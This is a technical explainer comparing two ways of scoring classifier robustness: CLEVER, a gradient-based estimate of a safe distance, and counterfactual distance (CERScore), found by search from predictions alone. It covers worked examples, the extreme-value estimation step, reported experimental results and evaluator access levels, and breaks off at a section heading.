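# Scoring a classifier's robustness: CLEVER and counterfactual distance compared

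## What a robustness score tries to measure

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "bus" for an image, or "approve" or "deny" for a loan application. It is robust at an input if only a large change to that input alters its decision. CLEVER and CERScore both measure robustness by the distance from an input to the point where the decision changes. CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), from 2018, uses samples of the model's gradients to estimate a lower bound on this distance, within which the decision should stay the same. CERScore (Counterfactual Explanation-based Robustness Score), from 2019, needs only the model's predictions. It is the average distance from a set of inputs to the nearest inputs with a different decision that a search could find. Each of these distances is an upper bound, since the search may have missed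 a closer input.

### Decisions and their boundary

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Such a network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and outputs one number per class. Its decision is the class with the largest output. The margin is the output for the chosen class minus the output for another class, so it is positive at the input and zero where the two outputs are equal. The points where the decision changes form the decision boundary.

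For image classifiers, this boundary can run very close to ordinary pictures. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give the example of VGG-19, an image-recognition network. It might recognise a tiger cat, then label the same picture a bus after a slight but specific change to the pixel values. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The US standards agency NIST (2025) explains in its survey of attacks on machine learning that the change can be too small for a person to see. People still assign the altered image to its original class.

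Work on explaining automated decisions calls nearly the same object a counterfactual. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019), the paper that introduced CERScore, defines a counterfactual as a generated input that is as close as possible to the original but receives a different outcome. Its example is a loan applicant who would have succeeded with $5,000 more in yearly income and a credit score 30 points higher. Finding this counterfactual is the same mathematical problem as finding the smallest attack, since both require the nearest input on the other side of the boundary.

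### The minimum distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define the robustness of a classifier at a point x as the size of the smallest change r that alters the decision k:

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖ subject to k(x + r) ≠ k(x)

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced CLEVER, calls this minimum distance the "minimum adversarial distortion". It is defined for a single input, so evaluators score a whole classifier by taking the mean or median over many inputs.

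A robustness score is hard to interpret without knowing how the size of a change is measured. Three measures, or norms, are standard. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the coordinates. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. For example, changing one pixel by 0.5 is as large in ℓ2 as changing a hundred pixels by 0.05 each. But the second change is ten times larger in ℓ1 (5 against 0.5) and ten times smaller in ℓ∞ (0.05 against 0.5). The choice of norm can therefore change which of two classifiers scores as more robust.

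None of these three norms tracks human perception especially well. A slight rotation of a picture leaves its content intact but may be a huge change in any of them. For images, Sharma and colleagues replace the norms with a distance based on an index of structural similarity.

The minimum distance also does not measure whether the original decision was right or how common decision-changing inputs are. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that is useless because it gives every possible input the same class, yet no change ever alters its decision. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) points out that the distance to the nearest decision-changing input conveys little about whether that input is a lone exception or one of many.

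### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

The exact minimum distance is usually infeasible to compute for a network of practical size. In ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, deciding whether a decision-changing input exists within a given distance is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. Approximating the distance is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true ℓ1 distance, where n is the number of neurons. Evaluators therefore work with bounds on the distance.

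An upper bound on the minimum distance is easy to find. If a search finds an input at distance 6 that gets a different decision, the minimum distance is at most 6, however the search worked. Anyone can check the result with a single query. But a search that finds nothing within distance 6 doesn't prove that the minimum distance is greater than 6, because it may have missed such an input.

A lower bound is a safe radius, a distance within which no change to the input alters the decision. It covers infinitely many inputs, so testing them one by one cannot establish it. That requires an argument about how the classifier behaves between the tested points, typically a limit on how fast the margin can change. A certificate provides this argument, either as a proof or as a statement with a stated probability of error.

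An estimate of a lower bound is weaker than an actual lower bound because it may exceed the minimum distance. Weng and colleagues present CLEVER as an estimator of the lower bound. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, citing a 2018 critique by Ian Goodfellow, describes the estimate as often higher than a known upper bound, which could never happen with a true lower bound. Likewise, a distance is only a guess at an upper bound if the evaluator extrapolates where the boundary should lie and never runs the classifier at that point. An average of counterfactual distances over a few thousand images only estimates the average over all images, even though each distance is a valid upper bound for its own image.

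### A linear example

In one case all of this can be worked out by hand. Take a classifier with two classes, two input coordinates and the margin

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

At the input (3, 4) the margin is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. The gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes with each coordinate, is (3, 4) everywhere. Its ℓ2 norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so a step of length t can lower the margin by at most 5t. This proves a lower bound of 20/5 = 4 on the length of any step that reduces the margin to zero.

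Stepping directly against the gradient gives the upper bound. For the linear case, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the shortest step to the boundary as minus the margin, divided by the squared norm of the gradient, times the gradient. Here that is −(20/25) × (3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and leads to the point (0.6, 0.8). The margin there is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0, so the point is a tie. DeepFool, the search method in their paper, lengthens its final step by 2 percent to cross the boundary, which here gives a counterfactual at distance 4.08. A smaller overshoot brings the distance as close to 4 as one likes, so the lower bound and the distance to the nearest counterfactual coincide.

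The calculation depends on the norm, because the margin's steepness must be measured per unit of distance in that norm. If every coordinate may move by up to t, the margin can fall by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the ℓ∞ distance is 20/7, or about 2.86. If only the total movement across coordinates counts, the margin falls most when all of that movement is in x₂, the more influential coordinate.

| Norm for the change | Fastest fall in the margin per unit | Minimum distance | Nearest boundary point |
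|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | 5 | (3, −1) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 20/7 | (1/7, 8/7) |

With more than two classes, we divide the margin by the steepness for each rival class and keep the smallest result. The nearest rival is not always the class with the second-highest score. For example, a rival with margin 20 and steepness 5 is at distance 4, while one with margin 30 and steepness 10 is at distance 3.

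Real networks are not linear, so the two bounds differ. Suppose the margin in the example still falls by 5 per unit over the first unit of distance towards the boundary, but by 10 per unit after that. The margin drops from 20 to 15 over the first unit and reaches zero after another 1.5 units, so the true minimum distance is 2.5. The local Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the margin can change anywhere in the region, is now 10. Dividing the margin by this constant gives 20/10 = 2, a valid but somewhat conservative lower bound. Someone who sampled gradients only close to the input would find a rate of 5 and report a safe distance of 20/5 = 4, which is well past the boundary.

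An imperfect search overestimates the minimum distance to the boundary. In the original linear example, a search that varied only x₁ would have to move 20/3, or about 6.7, to reach the boundary, which is a valid but loose upper bound. Something similar happens on real networks. The shortest ℓ2 step meets the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) uses this as a test. The steps that DeepFool finds often fail it, so they are not necessarily minimal.

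Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far off a good search can be. They used a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons that reads MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each of ten digits and each of the nine wrong labels, they first ran the CW attack, Carlini and Wagner's gradient-based search for the smallest decision-changing perturbation. A verification program then tried to prove that nothing closer existed. Each attempt produced either a proof, which raised the lower bound, or a closer counterfactual, which reduced the upper bound, and the process stopped when the two were within 0.001 of each other. In ℓ∞ it finished for 38 of the 90 cases. In those cases, the attack's average distance was 0.042 and the true average was 0.038, an average improvement of just under 12 percent. In many individual cases,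 however, the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the attack's result, because the search had settled in a local minimum. The attack was therefore more reliable for the average distance than for any single input, and this result comes from a very small network.

When a full proof takes too much computation, the gap can be much wider. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares provable lower bounds that need less computation with the results of a gradient-based search, on ten MNIST digits. For networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distances the search found, and the true values lie between the two.

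### Who can see what

An evaluator's access to the model determines which of these numbers they can compute. With white-box access, the evaluator can read the model's internals and compute its gradients. With query access, the evaluator can only submit inputs and receive outputs, which may be numerical scores or just a label. Scores are much more useful than labels, which show only which side of the decision boundary an input is on. With scores, the evaluator can see the decision weaken as the input changes and can roughly estimate the gradient from many queries.

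The term "black-box" alone is not enough to know whether an evaluator has confidence scores, because sources use it differently. NIST counts an attack with access to confidence scores as black-box. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, place a language model's sampling probabilities under "grey-box" access, a middle category for limited internal information.

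Developers have white-box access to their own models, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights, but outside auditors of proprietary systems generally do not. Casper and colleagues found that external audits of leading systems had relied mainly on queries, and two years later this had only partly changed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access. They propose three levels of access and match them to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. White-box access falls under the code's "more innovative" processes, which go beyond both best practice and the state of the art. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide how much access outsiders get. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI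 signed agreements with four independent assessors to work as embedded evaluators, though the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that this falls short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had promised. These audits mostly concern large language models rather than image classifiers, but the same limit applies to robustness scores, because an auditor without gradients cannot compute CLEVER in its original form.

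A customer of a remote service has query access, but what the queries return varies by service. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that real applications rarely exposed scores, and they tested their label-only search on two commercial image-recognition models from Clarifai. Some current services do return scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful content that returns yes-or-no flags and a score for each category. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind this service, so a counterfactual found today may not work on the next version.

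### The dispute

Researchers disagree about which kind of robustness score to trust. Weng and colleagues prefer to estimate robustness from gradients. They object to search because its result depends on the attack as well as the network, so a model trained against one attack can look robust to it and still fall to another. Sharma and colleagues prefer search because it works on any model that answers queries, and each distance corresponds to an actual input. A third camp regards both methods as poor substitutes for proof. Carlini and colleagues point to seven defences from a single 2018 conference that were later found vulnerable to attack. But proof takes a lot of computation, and at the time it was feasible only for networks of a few hundred units. Cullen and colleagues add that even a valid certificate can mislead, because users may hear "guaranteed" and assume that the input is clean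 and the prediction correct, neither of which a certificate establishes.

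## CLEVER: estimating a safe distance from gradients

### The case for a score without an attack

When CLEVER appeared in 2018, researchers usually measured a network's robustness by attacking it and recording how often the attack succeeded and how large a change it needed. Such results are ambiguous. If the average distance that an attack finds doubles after developers add a defence, the decision boundary may have moved further from the inputs, or the attack may have become worse at finding it. Weng and colleagues therefore wanted a score that does not depend on the attack.

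CLEVER was inspired by BLEU, a standard score for machine-generated text, and the Inception score for generated images. Both measure the quality of the output regardless of how the system produced it. A similar robustness score would depend only on the network and the input, so it would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The score also had to work on large networks, and the existing attack-independent methods did not. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up by much the same team, notes that verifying a network of a few hundred neurons could take a few hours for one input. A much faster method calculates a limit on how strongly each layer can amplify a change, then multiplies these limits together. The product is a global Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outputs can change anywhere in the input space. But it is usually far too high,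 because it assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as it can.

The closest forerunner of CLEVER is *Formal guarantees on the robustness of a classifier against adversarial manipulation* (2017), by Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko. They proved a lower bound on the minimum distance using a local Lipschitz constant, which covers only a region around the input and so gives a much tighter bound than a global constant would. Using the bound requires knowing the local constant, but they derived a formula for it only for networks with one hidden layer and the smooth activation function softplus. Such a formula is hard to derive for deeper networks. CLEVER keeps their bound but estimates the constant from sampled gradients. The estimate may be too low, so the bound is no longer guaranteed, but the method can be used on networks such as the 50-layer ResNet-50.

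### Deriving the bound

Let x₀ be the input, c the class that the classifier chooses there, and j a rival class. The margin is g(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_c and f_j are the outputs for the two classes. Suppose that some number L limits how fast the margin can change:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L ‖x − y‖

This is the Lipschitz inequality. Now take y to be the original input and x the input after a change δ. The inequality then gives

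g(x₀ + δ) ≥ g(x₀) − L ‖δ‖

The right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g(x₀)/L, the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant. Within that distance, class j's score stays below class c's, whatever the direction of the change.

The next step is to get L from gradients. If g is differentiable, the mean value theorem says that somewhere on the straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ there is a point z at which the gradient accounts for the whole change:

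g(x₀ + δ) − g(x₀) = ∇g(z) · δ

Hölder's inequality then bounds the product on the right by ‖∇g(z)‖_q ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 and the ℓp and ℓq norms are called dual. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other. So if we measure changes to the input in ℓ∞, we must measure the gradient in ℓ1, and vice versa. This explains the linear example above, where the rates for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes were 4, 5 and 7. These are the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms of the gradient (3, 4).

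We do not know where z lies, so we let L be the largest gradient norm anywhere in the region that δ might reach. Weng and colleagues call L the cross Lipschitz constant because it concerns the difference between two outputs, and the "CL" in CLEVER stands for "Cross Lipschitz".

Each rival class has its own margin and its own constant, L_j, and therefore its own bound. As in the linear case, the bound for the input is the smallest of these.

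Finally, the region needs a size. Weng and colleagues use a ball of radius R around the input, which contains every point within distance R in the chosen norm. The constant for this ball says nothing about the margin outside it. If the division gives a safe distance greater than R, only R is justified, so they cap the result:

lower bound = min over j ≠ c of min( (f_c(x₀) − f_j(x₀)) / L_j , R )

If L_j is the exact maximum for every rival, this is a proven lower bound on the minimum distance. CLEVER is the same expression with each L_j estimated. Sometimes only one rival matters, for example when an attacker wants a stop sign to be read as a speed limit sign. The score for that rival is called targeted, and the minimum over all rivals is called untargeted.

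The mean value theorem requires a derivative at every point along the path, but a ReLU network's gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. A straight path crosses only a finite number of these switches, so Weng and colleagues split the path there, apply the theorem to each piece, and add up the changes. The total is still at most L times the length of the path if L is now the largest one-sided directional derivative, which is the steepest rate at which the margin changes as one leaves a point in some direction. Hein and Andriushchenko's version covered only differentiable functions, so this lemma extends the bound to ReLU networks, the kind most common in practice at the time. Sampling still works because a random point almost never falls exactly on a switch.

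### A curved example

Even with the exact Lipschitz constant, the bound can be much too low. Take a single input coordinate and the margin

g(x) = 1 − x²

at the input x = 0. The margin there is 1, and it reaches zero at x = 1 and x = −1, so the true minimum distance is 1.

The slope of the margin is −2x. Within distance R of the input its largest size is 2R, at the two ends of the interval. The score is therefore

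min( 1/(2R), R )

With R = 1, the bound is 0.5, half the true distance. With R = 5, the radius Weng and colleagues used in all their experiments, it is only 0.1, because the steepest slope in the interval is 10. That slope occurs at x = 5, far beyond the decision boundary, but the bound is calculated as if the margin could fall that steeply from the start.

If the radius is too small, the cap limits the score. With R = 0.3, the slope never exceeds 0.6 and the division gives 1.67, but the cap reduces the score to 0.3. The highest possible score is about 0.71, at R = 1/√2, where the two terms are equal. It can't be higher because the method uses only the steepest slope within the radius and ignores how flat the curve is near the input.

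The example also shows that a CLEVER score means little unless the radius is reported with it. Two evaluators who chose different radii would report 0.5 and 0.1 here, even with perfect information about the same classifier, and both would be right that the decision is safe within their reported distance.

### Estimating the largest gradient

For a real network, finding the largest gradient norm in the ball is the hard part. Computing a gradient at one point is easy with backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks. But an MNIST digit has 784 coordinates, an image from CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes) has 3,072, and an image prepared for an ImageNet network has 150,528. No search can cover a ball with so many dimensions. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes exact computation of the local constant as intractable,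 and so Weng and colleagues sample instead. For one input and one rival class, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 points uniformly at random from the ball of radius R = 5 around the input.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at each point and take its dual norm.
3. Keep the largest of the 1,024 norms and discard the rest.
4. Repeat this until there are 500 batches, and so 500 maxima.
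5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and read off its upper endpoint. This is the estimate of the Lipschitz constant.
6. Divide the margin at the original input by the estimate, and cap the result at R.

This takes 512,000 gradients for each rival class. The untargeted score is the smallest result from running the algorithm once per rival class.

The fit is meant to extrapolate from the batch maxima to the value that they approach but do not reach. Using the largest sampled norm would be simpler, but that norm can never exceed the true maximum and will usually fall short of it, which would make the safe distance too large. The samples don't directly show how large this error is.

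The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. The theorem concerns the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution. If this maximum can be shifted and rescaled so that, as n grows, its distribution approaches a limit that is not a single point, that limit must belong to one of three families: Gumbel, Fréchet or reverse Weibull.

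Only the reverse Weibull family has a finite upper end. Its cumulative distribution, the probability that the maximum is at most y, is

G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a

Here a is the upper limit on the maxima, b sets the spread of the distribution, and c sets its shape. Gradient norms in the ball have an upper limit if the margin has a finite Lipschitz constant, so Weng and colleagues choose this family and use a as their estimate of that constant. They fit the three parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the 500 observed maxima most probable.

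The curved example shows how this works. With R = 5, a random point x lies anywhere between −5 and 5 with equal probability, so the size of the slope, 2|x|, is spread evenly between 0 and 10. The probability that all 1,024 slopes in a batch stay below 10 − s is

(1 − s/10)^1024 ≈ exp(−102.4 s)

This is a reverse Weibull distribution with endpoint a = 10, scale b of about 0.0098 and shape c = 1. The average batch maximum is about 9.99, so the fit extrapolates only about 0.01 to reach the true constant. The resulting score is 0.1, as before, and almost all of the shortfall from the true distance of 1 comes from the bound rather than the sampling. Real networks are much harder to sample well, because the steepest regions may take up a tiny part of a ball with thousands of dimensions.

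Wood and Zhang had already used extreme value theory in 1996 to estimate the Lipschitz constants of functions of one variable, from slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients.

To check the fit, Weng and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far a set of samples departs from a proposed distribution. They calculated the share of images for which the test did not reject the reverse Weibull distribution at the 5 percent level. Across 11 networks, two norms and three choices of rival class, this share was never below 93.3 percent, and it was above 99 percent for most combinations. This is good evidence that the distribution describes the batch maxima they collected, but weaker evidence about its endpoint, which lies beyond all of those maxima.

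Weng and Zhang note in *clever.py*, the script that computes the scores, that the standard fitting routine can settle on bad values if it starts too far from the right shape. The script starts from seven shape values between 0.1 and 100 and keeps the fit with the best p-value in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It also adds a small penalty on large shape values, because the parameters sometimes grew towards infinity. If even the best p-value is below 0.001, the script discards the fitted curve and uses the largest sampled norm, the simple estimate that the method was meant to improve on. The script does not cap scores at the sampling radius R.

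### Second-order CLEVER

The curved example fails because the steepest slope alone doesn't show where the slope is steep. In October 2018, Weng and colleagues proposed a version that also accounts for curvature, using the exact gradient at the input and a limit on how quickly the gradient can change from there.

Suppose the margin at the input is γ and the ℓ2 norm of its gradient there is b. Let a be the largest curvature of the margin anywhere in the ball. More exactly, a is the largest spectral norm of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and the spectral norm is the most that a matrix can stretch any vector. A second-order Taylor expansion then gives

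g(x₀ + δ) ≥ γ − b‖δ‖ − ½ a‖δ‖²

The first-order bound subtracts a single term that uses the worst slope in the ball. Here the linear term uses only the slope at the input, and the squared term allows for the slope getting worse along the way. Setting the right-hand side to zero and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the ℓ2 formula:

lower bound = min( (−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a , R )

For g(x) = 1 − x² at x = 0, the margin γ is 1, the slope b is 0 and the second derivative is −2 everywhere, so a = 2. The formula gives √4/2 = 1, which is exactly the true distance. The result is the same for any R of at least 1 because a doesn't change with the size of the ball.

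The largest curvature, like the first-order constant, has to be estimated by sampling. For each random point in the ball, the algorithm computes the spectral norm of the Hessian by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until the vector lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. It then fits the extreme value distribution to the batch maxima as before. The method requires a twice-differentiable network, such as one with tanh, sigmoid or softplus activations. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous.

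Weng and colleagues compared the two versions on a 7-layer convolutional network with tanh activations, which classified 72.6 percent of CIFAR-10 validation images correctly. Both versions used 100 batches of 200 points. For each image, they chose three rival classes: the one with the lowest score, a random one, and the runner-up. They also ran the CW attack with the same classes as targets.

| Rival class | First-order score | Second-order score | Images with a higher second-order score | CW distance |
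|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely | 0.057 | 0.051 | 46% | 0.310 |
| Random | 0.049 | 0.036 | 24% | 0.264 |
| Runner-up | 0.024 | 0.026 | 82% | 0.101 |

For random rivals, the second-order score was worse on about three-quarters of the images, but for runners-up it was better on 82 percent, with an average improvement of 58 percent on those images. Improvement matters most for runners-up because the runner-up is usually the easiest class to reach. However, the average score for runners-up barely changed, which suggests that the gains were mostly on images whose scores were low to begin with.

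The second-order version can do worse, plausibly because it assumes that the strongest curvature in the ball acts along the whole path, so that the slope keeps getting steeper. In a real network, strong curvature may be confined to a small area, and the slope then never gets as steep as the formula allows. The first-order version avoids this error because it uses the largest slope in the ball. If the constants were exact, both versions would give valid lower bounds, and one could keep the larger for each image. But the constants are estimated, so always keeping the larger would also favour bounds that are too high because of estimation error.

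Both versions gave distances well below the CW attack's, with the better average at about a quarter of the CW distance for runners-up and less than a fifth for the other rivals. The true minimum distance may lie anywhere in that gap.

### How the scores compare with attack distances

The main test of CLEVER in the original paper compared its scores with the distances found by attacks. A good estimate of a lower bound should be smaller than the distance a strong attack finds, but not so small that it is useless. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores for 100 test images on each of eight networks, four trained on MNIST and four on CIFAR-10. Each group of four consisted of a network with a single hidden layer, a 7-layer convolutional network, and two versions of that convolutional network with different defences. One defence was defensive distillation, which retrains the network on the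 output probabilities of an earlier version. The other was bounded ReLU, which caps the value that a unit can pass on.

These are the average ℓ2 distances:

| Network | MNIST, CW attack | MNIST, CLEVER | CIFAR-10, CW attack | CIFAR-10, CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| 7-layer convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| With defensive distillation | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
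| With bounded ReLU | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The CLEVER average is below the attack average in all eight cases. It is closest for the networks with one hidden layer, at 74 percent of the attack distance on MNIST and 87 percent on CIFAR-10. For the deeper networks it ranges from 62 percent down to 28 percent. Because these are averages, the score for an individual image could still exceed the distance that an attack found for it, as happened on some ImageNet networks.

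The gap is much wider in ℓ∞. I-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient, is the best comparison there because it found shorter distances than CW on all eight networks. The CLEVER averages were between about 8 and 31 percent of the I-FGSM distances. For the undefended convolutional network on MNIST, CLEVER gave 0.057 and I-FGSM gave 0.288. Scores this far below the attack distances are consistent with a lower bound, but they do not narrow down the minimum distance much.

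Weng and colleagues also treat the scores as evidence about the two defences. Defensive distillation raised both the CLEVER score and the attack distance on both datasets. Bounded ReLU lowered both on CIFAR-10, and they conclude that it is ineffective there. In the untargeted MNIST results, however, bounded ReLU raised the average CLEVER score from 0.721 to 0.833 but lowered the average attack distance from 1.500 to 1.337. These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the attack may have missed closer counterfactuals for the undefended network. But someone comparing the two networks would choose differently depending on which score they used.

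The CLEVER paper also suggests using the score to check for unseen attacks. If the score is far below the distance that an attack finds, a better attack may exist. A large gap is a reasonable prompt to keep searching, but steep gradients far beyond the boundary can also cause one by lowering the score. In the curved example with R = 5, the score is a tenth of the distance to the nearest counterfactual, even though the attack has already found the true minimum and no better attack can exist. The paper's experiments also used a radius of 5, which is about 6 to 110 times the average ℓ2 scores in the table (0.045 to 0.865), so steep gradients far beyond the boundary may have lowered those scores too.

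The CLEVER code repository, now hosted by IBM, includes an example that scores a ResNet-50 network on a photograph of a bustard, a large ground bird, using 100 batches of 512 points. The runner-up class is the ptarmigan, another bird. The ℓ2 CLEVER score for that class is 0.132, and the CW attack needs a change of 0.160. For a randomly chosen class, the pay phone, the score is 0.612 and the attack distance is 0.820. For the least likely class, the chickadee, they are 0.644 and 0.853. The scores are between 75 and 83 percent of the attack distances, and both methods rank the three classes in the same order. The score also varies widely with the norm. For the ptarmigan, it is 0.993 in ℓ1 and 0.0006 in ℓ∞.

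### Running cost

CLEVER's running time depends mainly on how many gradients it needs. Weng and colleagues timed one batch of 1,024 points on a single GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. It took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet (a network designed to be small), 5.0 seconds for ResNet-50 and 8.9 seconds for Inception-v3. At 500 batches, scoring one image against one rival class therefore takes about 42 minutes for ResNet-50 and about 74 minutes for Inception-v3.

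Fewer batches are often enough. When Weng and colleagues varied the number between 50 and 500, the scores for most networks hardly changed. They recommend starting with a small number and doubling it until the score is stable. With 50 batches, the ResNet-50 image takes about four minutes. The exception was the MNIST network with bounded ReLU, whose estimates depended on the number of batches. This network also had the lowest pass rate in the goodness-of-fit test, and its score rose while its attack distance fell.

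The untargeted score takes much longer to compute when there are many classes. ImageNet networks distinguish 1,000 classes, so each image has 999 rivals. At 42 minutes per rival, one ResNet-50 image would take 29 days on that card. Weng and colleagues reported untargeted scores only for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each. For larger problems, the repository hosted by IBM recommends the score for the runner-up class as a rough substitute. This is usually sensible, but it can overestimate the untargeted score and never underestimate it, because the untargeted score is the minimum over all rivals.

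Even so, these running times were short for 2018. An hour on one graphics card was enough to produce an estimate for a network with dozens of layers, which was far too large for exact verification. Provable lower bounds weren't available at this scale either. Weng and colleagues wrote that non-trivial ones existed only for MNIST and CIFAR networks.

### Software

Most people who want to compute CLEVER can use the implementation in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library for attacking, defending and evaluating machine learning models. IBM researchers created the library, and it is still under development. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the same procedure as the original paper: sample points in the ball, keep the batch maxima, fit the reverse Weibull distribution and divide. The algorithm includes the cap at R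 because the estimated constant might not apply to larger changes.

The current documentation for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module lists one function each for the targeted and untargeted scores. Both accept only classifiers that can supply gradients for individual classes. The user must also choose the number of batches, the number of points per batch, the radius and the norm, none of which has a default value. The same module offers an attack-based score called empirical robustness, for which the user must name an attack instead. The library therefore reflects the distinction that Weng and colleagues drew, but a score without an attack still depends on the evaluator's choices.

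The two implementations also fit the distribution slightly differently. The library's functions take a single starting value for its shape, 1 by default, whereas Weng and Zhang try seven because a poor starting value can lead to a poor fit. Scores may therefore differ even when all other settings match.

### A white-box estimate

CLEVER is a white-box method, even though it never runs an attack. It needs the gradient of the margin at hundreds of thousands of points, and backpropagation can compute these only with access to the network's internals. In a section of *On Extensions of CLEVER* titled "CLEVER is a White-Box Evaluation Tool", Weng and colleagues describe the method as a tool for network designers who know how their network processes its input. They were replying to Goodfellow's critique that gradient masking can make the score too high. Their answer relies on white-box access, because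 an evaluator who knows that a defence hides the gradients can work around it. The same point appears in the repository hosted by IBM, which dismisses the critique as "not applicable" to the paper.

CLEVER's developers were less consistent about whether the score is a guarantee. The original paper calls CLEVER an estimate of the lower bound, but its conclusion also lists "strong theoretical guarantees" among the advantages. Those guarantees hold only when the formula uses the exact Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER estimates. An abstract for a conference run by O'Reilly and Intel goes further, saying that CLEVER "effectively estimates a certified attack lower bound" below which no attack can succeed. That is true of a certified bound, but an attack can succeed below an estimated one if the estimate is too high.

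Recent papers still describe CLEVER in different ways. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, correctly says that the method is scalable and its estimates are often tight, but that it provides no formal certificate. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* mentions CLEVER right after saying that researchers seek tighter upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, although a sampled estimate is not an upper bound. Newer methods such as *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) do compute provable upper bounds on the local constant, and dividing the margin by such a bound gives a formal certificate.

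Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, count CLEVER among the established attack-independent measures and propose an alternative based on how sensitive the output probabilities are to small changes. They argue, among other things, that the established measures are difficult to scale to Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. This criticism applies more clearly to exact Lipschitz computation than to CLEVER, which needs one gradient per sampled point whatever the architecture, though each gradient takes more computation in a larger network.

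Some recent work uses the name CLEVER for a different measure. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) tests models that detect attacks on computer networks, and introduces CLEVER as an approximation to the smallest change that causes a misclassification. But for each class it reports an average distance in feature space, and takes low values to mean that the class's samples cluster tightly. This distance is not a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, so its values cannot be compared with the scores of Weng and colleagues.

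## Counterfactual distance: scoring robustness from predictions alone

### The case for working from predictions

CLEVER needs gradients to score a model, and many models have none. A decision tree, for example, sorts inputs into regions through a series of yes-or-no tests, so its output is constant within each region and jumps at the borders. Some inputs also rule out gradients. A loan application may list an occupation, and there is no small step from "technical support" to "manager". Other models have gradients that the evaluator cannot access. Sharma and colleagues point out that a company may not want to reveal how its model works but must still comply with regulations.

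A method that needs only predictions works in all of these cases, and an evaluator can use it to compare a decision tree with a neural network. The evaluator can also check the result with a single query.

The same input can also explain the decision to the person it affects. Sharma and colleagues therefore use one search to explain decisions, measure robustness and check fairness. To check fairness, they average the counterfactual distance over the members of a group and call the result the group's burden. A higher burden means that the group's members would, on average, have to change more to get a favourable prediction. In a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the burden was higher for people recorded as Black or as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups.

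### Origins in explanation

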